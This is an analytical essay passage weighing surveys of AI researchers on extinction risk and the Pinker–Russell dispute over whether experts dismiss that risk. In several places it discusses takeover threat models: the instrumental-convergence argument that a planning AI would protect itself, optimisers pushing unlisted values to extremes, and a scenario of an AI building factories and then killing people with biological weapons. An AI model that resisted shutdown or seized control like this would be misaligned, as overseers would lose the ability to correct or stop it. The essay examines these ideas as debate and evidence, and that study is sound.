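In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism for it. Others pointed out that some of the survey's funders also support campaigns about existential risk.

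Dietterich's objection to the assumption is strong against the 2016 survey, where the 5% came only from the question about HLMI. A researcher could give that answer and still think the danger negligible, believing that HLMI will never exist. The objection is weaker against the 2023 results, since the three newer questions don't make that assumption and the answers to them were at least as high. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because without a specified mechanism, respondents may be giving probabilities for quite different events. The phrase about disempowerment makes this problem worse.

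Grace conceded part of this in October 2025, when she answered her critics in *FAQ*, a post on the blog of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. She said it wasn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share might be low. The data therefore don't fully support newspaper headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Grace also discussed an experiment from a 2023 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubted that her respondents had made the same error, because someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged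 to enter a whole percentage would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This seems right, but nobody has asked AI researchers the question with the same comparisons and answer format, so we don't know how firmly they hold their 5%.

### Who didn't answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. It could be large here, because 79% of the people contacted in 2016 and 85% of those contacted in 2023 didn't answer. A self-selected sample can be very unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same extinction question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers. The Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are surely also more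 worried about it than most.

In Grace's 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, which contradicts some critics' suspicion that unworried researchers had given up halfway through. Grace calculated that the median answers to the extinction questions would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried. The team randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the extinction question, so only a quarter of respondents answered the one about the next 100 years. Other critics took that low share to mean that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions.

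People who never started the survey may also have differed from those who did. The team offered $50 for a survey that took about sixteen minutes, and the invitation described it only as being about "the future of AI progress". Grace's best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Hardly any of them can have joined to promote a cause, so it is unlikely that activists produced the result. However, this also means that much of the expert opinion here comes from people who have barely considered the matter.

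The survey represents the field's most prominent researchers least well. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues called the differences between respondents and non-respondents small, but in their own table the non-respondents averaged about 65% more citations and had spent longer in the field. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were again less likely to reply, as were those in industry. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, had correctly guessed that busy senior people would be missing. These differences in response may not matter much, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median risk.

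### Few name it first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, because they thought that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as oracles and hides their uncertainty. In June and July 2024 the team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses. They put the response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the analysed responses. One of the survey's questions was open-ended and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

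Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Karanam answered the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not", but granted that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Her team sorted the answers by hand and put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) into separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority but would rank fourth.

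This result is compatible with Grace's because the two questions measure different things. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will ruin humanity's future in fifty years may also be certain that people are using AI to spread lies today, and would then write "misinformation" in the box. If all nine of the imaginary researchers above did the same, none would name existential risk, even though their median estimate of it was 5%. Grace's own respondents ranked their concerns similarly. When her team asked in 2023 how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any danger on the list.

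The open question is a poor test of whether researchers dismiss existential risk, because people can take a risk seriously without naming it as their greatest worry, as most people who insure their homes against fire do. It does show what researchers think of when nobody has mentioned extinction, and the London team's results are good evidence against the claim that the field is preoccupied with it. Of the team's respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

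### Do the unworried know the arguments?

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 111 replied. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want it investigated.

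Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the term for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. Only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of the term. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggested that much scepticism may come from not having read the arguments.

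Unfamiliarity with the idea might explain why some people aren't worried, and Pinker's chapter, which hardly discusses it, would be an example. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. Field's experiment gives some reason to prefer this second explanation. He had each person read a short passage, in some cases the Russell essay that Grace had used, then asked about their beliefs again and found that they had barely changed. A short passage can't teach much, but it would probably have made more difference if ignorance were the main reason people weren't worried.

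### Testing the two summaries

Pinker wrote in 2019 that the AI threat was "dismissed by most AI researchers". The survey data then available don't support him. In a 2016 survey, at least half of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of human extinction, at 5% or more, and only 11% said the problem Russell described wasn't real.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and if slightly fewer than half of them would have given that answer, then most of the whole group would put the probability below 5%. The survey is therefore weak evidence that a majority of the whole group is above that threshold. But a researcher can put the probability below 5% without dismissing the threat. For Pinker to be right that most researchers dismiss it, the non-respondents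 would have to differ a great deal from the people who answered.

Most survey respondents thought the danger possible and wanted some research on it. In that sense, Pinker's critics are right to say that experts take the risk seriously. But the claim is misleading if it suggests that most are alarmed or think this research should displace other work. Even in 2023, when 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

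The surveys support the claim in Pinker's book, that most experts "aren't losing sleep", better than the claim in his letter. Respondents were not asked whether they were losing sleep, but in 2016 most expected HLMI to be decades away and to turn out well, and did not think Russell's problem was urgent.

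## Pinker's reply that this is an appeal to authority

In the January 2019 letter that Coyne posted on *Why Evolution Is True*, Pinker wrote that Torres's article did not answer the chapter's arguments and merely cited people who agreed with Torres. He also objected to the word "denialism", which he saw as an attempt to gain force from the phrase "climate denialism". He cited the 97% of climate scientists who accept climate change to argue that the two cases are nothing alike.

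Part of this charge is mistaken. Torres complained largely that Pinker had misrepresented people, and quoted Russell to show what Russell believes, which Russell knows best. The rest of the charge is fairer. Torres said in a comment under the letter that the Salon article was essentially meant to get people to read a longer critique, so anyone who read only the article would have missed most of the argument.

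The 97% figure in the climate comparison describes agreement that people are warming the planet, and very few climate scientists would say that warming will kill everyone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute consulted climate experts about a tournament on existential risks, and it left out the question of extinction from climate change because the experts thought it so unlikely. On extinction alone, then, AI researchers are more worried about AI than climate experts are about the climate. Pinker is right, though, that the two kinds of agreement are based on different evidence. Climate scientists agree because they have measured the warming and tested their models against it, and nobody can yet do the same for an AI catastrophe.

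### What the charge defeats

Pinker returned to the argument from authority in *Rationality* (2021). Supporters of Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, had said that "the smartest people in the world" expected a third of Americans to lose their jobs to automation within twelve years. Pinker called this a mild example of the fallacy. He added that brilliant scientists can be badly wrong outside their own subjects, and that people often write to him citing a Nobel laureate who denies climate change.

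Some readers objected that Pinker was wrong to call the sentence a fallacy, because if clever people are right more often than others, their predictions are at least weak evidence. Others defended him because Yang's supporters hadn't said who these people were or what they knew about the labour market. Both points seem right. The weight of an expert's opinion depends on our reasons for thinking that person reliable on the question, and Yang's supporters gave none, whereas critics who name Russell or Hinton have given some.

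How much the charge matters depends on how a critic uses expert opinion. If the critic's only argument that AI could kill everyone is that Hinton and Bengio are frightened, the charge succeeds. Pinker is entitled to ask why they are frightened, and naming more frightened people wouldn't answer him.

The charge of appealing to authority fails against a critic who cites researchers only to show that they don't dismiss the threat. Pinker himself made a claim about what researchers think, and their stated views are evidence of whether it is true.

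Critics also use expert opinion to argue that the idea isn't absurd. Many people laugh at the paper clip scenario and look no further. If they learn that someone who co-wrote the standard AI textbook takes the underlying problem seriously, they have a reason to find out what he means. They don't have to agree with him, so the charge of appealing to authority has little force here either.

In the letter, Pinker used the supposed agreement of AI researchers to explain why the AI threat deserves less belief than climate change. He was treating their opinion as evidence about the threat itself, so he can't object in principle when his critics do the same. He could consistently accuse them of appealing to authority if he had cited his own list and survey only to correct the impression that all the clever people were worried. He can still say that their experts are the wrong ones, or too few.

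### Whose opinion deserves deference

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, the experts' credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The worried researchers have excellent credentials in building AI, which should help them judge whether a training method tends to produce deceptive systems. Those credentials help much less in judging whether governments would notice in time or whether companies would hand over their factories to AI. In the 2023 passage on Marginal Revolution, Pinker complained that discussions of AI risk were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and the history of technology. He has a point, since a forecast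 of human extinction draws on all of these fields and no one is an expert in all of them.

Goldman thought the number of experts who agree matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If a hundred people believe something because they all trust the same guru, they add little to the guru's word. Researchers who worry about AI have often read the same few authors, and many of those who answered Grace's surveys had barely thought about the question, so the size of each group should count for less than it seems to.

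It is hard to judge either side by its interests, because both have them. Pinker wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of AI warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story. But some people who tell that story have given up jobs in the industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

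Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but "superforecasters" have proved unusually accurate at forecasting events a year or so ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 of them and 80 specialists in various risks. They made estimates, debated them in teams and then revised them. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, although some participants later said that few people in their teams had joined the discussion. The institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so its specialists may have been more worried than others in their field.

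Pinker has praised forecasters of this kind. In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, published by Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that "nerds" who put numbers on their beliefs regularly outperform pundits with big ideas. Their low estimate therefore supports him better than any list of sceptics. Still, 0.38% is about 1 in 260, which is a high risk for the end of humanity. Pinker has also pointed out that even the best forecasters do about as well as chance beyond five years or so, and 2100 was 78 years away.

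In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy wasn't clearly related to how likely they thought extinction was. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July. Knowing how to build AI may therefore help somewhat in predicting how fast it will improve, but the scores don't show whether it helps in predicting what AI will do to us.

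Someone who defers to the worried experts still has to choose among them. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% within 20 years, whereas the tournament's median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI disaster by 2100. Bengio told Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026) in January that new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin", but by the autumn he was warning that humanity was losing control.

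### How far a sceptic should move

Divided expert opinion should still move most sceptics a little. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is either 10% (a serious risk) or 0.1% (a slight one). She starts out 5% confident that the risk is serious. She then learns that about half of AI researchers give a very bad outcome at least a 5% chance. She would have given such a split a 60% probability if the risk were serious and 30% if it were slight, since frightening stories can worry people about a slight risk too.

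Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her original odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

(5 / 95) × (60 / 30) = 10 / 95

Odds of 10 to 95 are a probability of about 9.5%. Her confidence that the risk is serious has nearly doubled, but her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe has risen only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

A consensus would have raised her confidence much more. Suppose she thought there was a 40% chance that nearly all researchers would call the risk serious if it was, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. Learning that nearly all of them did would raise her confidence from 5% to 68%. The sound part of Pinker's climate comparison is that near-unanimity among people with good evidence is far more persuasive than a split.

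The answer depends heavily on the ratio. A sceptic who thinks a serious danger would have convinced almost everyone in the field by now should treat the split as evidence against such a danger. If she considers the split half as likely under a serious risk as under a slight one, her estimate falls from 5% to 2.6%. At the other extreme, she could double her odds for each worried researcher. Five researchers would then raise her estimate from 5% to 63%, but this assumes they reached their views independently. She can't choose a ratio from the opinions alone, because she also needs some idea of how good the researchers' reasons are.

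### Pinker and Russell on the reasons

Pinker and Russell argued about those reasons in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Pinker addressed an argument that his chapter had mostly passed over, that a machine will protect itself at all costs because it can't achieve its goal once someone has destroyed it. He called this fallacious, noting that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

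These examples show that complex systems need not protect themselves. But an iPhone doesn't plan, and the bee's death serves the colony. Omohundro's argument is about systems that plan. It implies that such a system will preserve itself when that helps its goal and sacrifice itself when that helps more. Russell cited Omohundro on resources too, and said he knew of no serious thinker who expected AI to have a will to dominate.

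Pinker's main objection was that the disaster stories all involve a machine with one goal, and no competent engineer would build such a machine. Even a car, he argued, has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring", because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and designers will leave things out. Nobody's list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, he said, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

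He added that an optimiser tends to set anything its designers left out to an extreme value. For example, a machine might divide a city's budget between transport, clean air and quiet, but be designed to value only the first two. It would spend nothing on quiet, because that money would not help it achieve either goal. Adding quiet as a third goal would fix that fault, but the same thing would happen to anything still missing.

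This is a good answer to Pinker's point about cars. Pinker replied that a machine that pursued a goal so blindly would be unintelligent. Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". By that definition, intelligent machines are safe, but engineers still have to find out how to build one.

Russell also had a real example of experts giving a powerful system the wrong goal. LeCun had told him on Facebook that someone would have to be extremely stupid to do this and then deploy the system worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, or how often users click on what they see. LeCun said Facebook had stopped optimising for it years before because it was the incorrect objective. The mistake didn't cause human extinction, and the company eventually corrected it, roughly as Pinker would expect. But the engineers found the fault after deployment, when billions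 of people were already using the system.

Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on a huge number of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuits. Testing a superhuman system would be far harder, because the testers would need to simulate everything it might do in the world. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for testers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to outwit everyone flawlessly. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a machine's plan works perfectly the first time, but a weaker one to scenarios in which a machine makes mistakes and still does harm.

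Pinker said that some people treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a minute probability justifies any expense. By that reasoning, he said, we should also prepare for the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils that will nibble everyone to death". Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of these gerbils, Pinker would surely ask whether it was a good idea. Russell was right that the comparison leaves out the investment, which is the main reason for thinking powerful AI likely. He didn't defend the reasoning about infinite losses, but his argument didn't depend on it, because he thought the risk came from how people were actually designing AI.

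Russell and Pinker disagreed less than their tone suggests. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI", because he expected early warnings and strict limits on further development if nobody could solve the problem. He thought people would avoid the disaster partly because someone had pointed it out. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the AI community's common sense, but he still thought the examples were too far-fetched to help engineers.

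Russell did cite other experts. He said that most AI experts expected superintelligent AI around the middle of the century, sooner than he did, and that a former president of the field's main association had written that Russell was right about the risks. But he also gave his reasons, and the conversation would have lost little without the endorsements.

### What Pinker has said since

Two years later Pinker debated the matter again with Aaronson, who published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker now called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, arguing that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He concluded that there would be no superintelligence and no existential threat.

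Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine a computer simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original and, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and cited his impractical hopes for world government. He also repeated his point about testing, since the sped-up Einstein would still have to wait for results from space probes and particle accelerators. This wait limits how quickly such a machine could change the world, but Aaronson needed only one conceivable machine that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, and a few thousand tireless Einsteins would seem to qualify.

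In the same exchange Pinker admitted that language models had proved his intuitions wrong about what such networks could do, but he doubted that each larger version of GPT would avoid the silly mistakes of the one before. Four years later, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) went through Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and argued that later models had overcome them each time. GPT-4, for instance, could add one trophy to two, which GPT-3 had trouble doing. By Goldman's test of track records, this makes Pinker a less reliable guide to what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because someone can underestimate a machine's abilities and still be right that it won't try to hurt anyone.

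Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate that September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), saying that competitive debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander warmly but stood by his claim that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the paper clip scenario.

In November he followed this with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI spreads factories across the planet and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Days later he appeared on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), whose topics included the source of such precise-sounding odds.

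Pinker's view of extinction has therefore changed very little since 2018. He still accepts that AI can do harm and still thinks the catastrophes are far-fetched. It is less clear whether he has answered Hinton and Bengio. His main opponent in 2026 has been Alexander, a psychiatrist. In a June 2024 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2024), Pinker said the doomers had not "made a good case" and did not discuss Hinton or Bengio, although both had publicly changed their minds the year before. He also repeated that a designed system "wants what we tell it to want", which Bengio disputes in his account of training.
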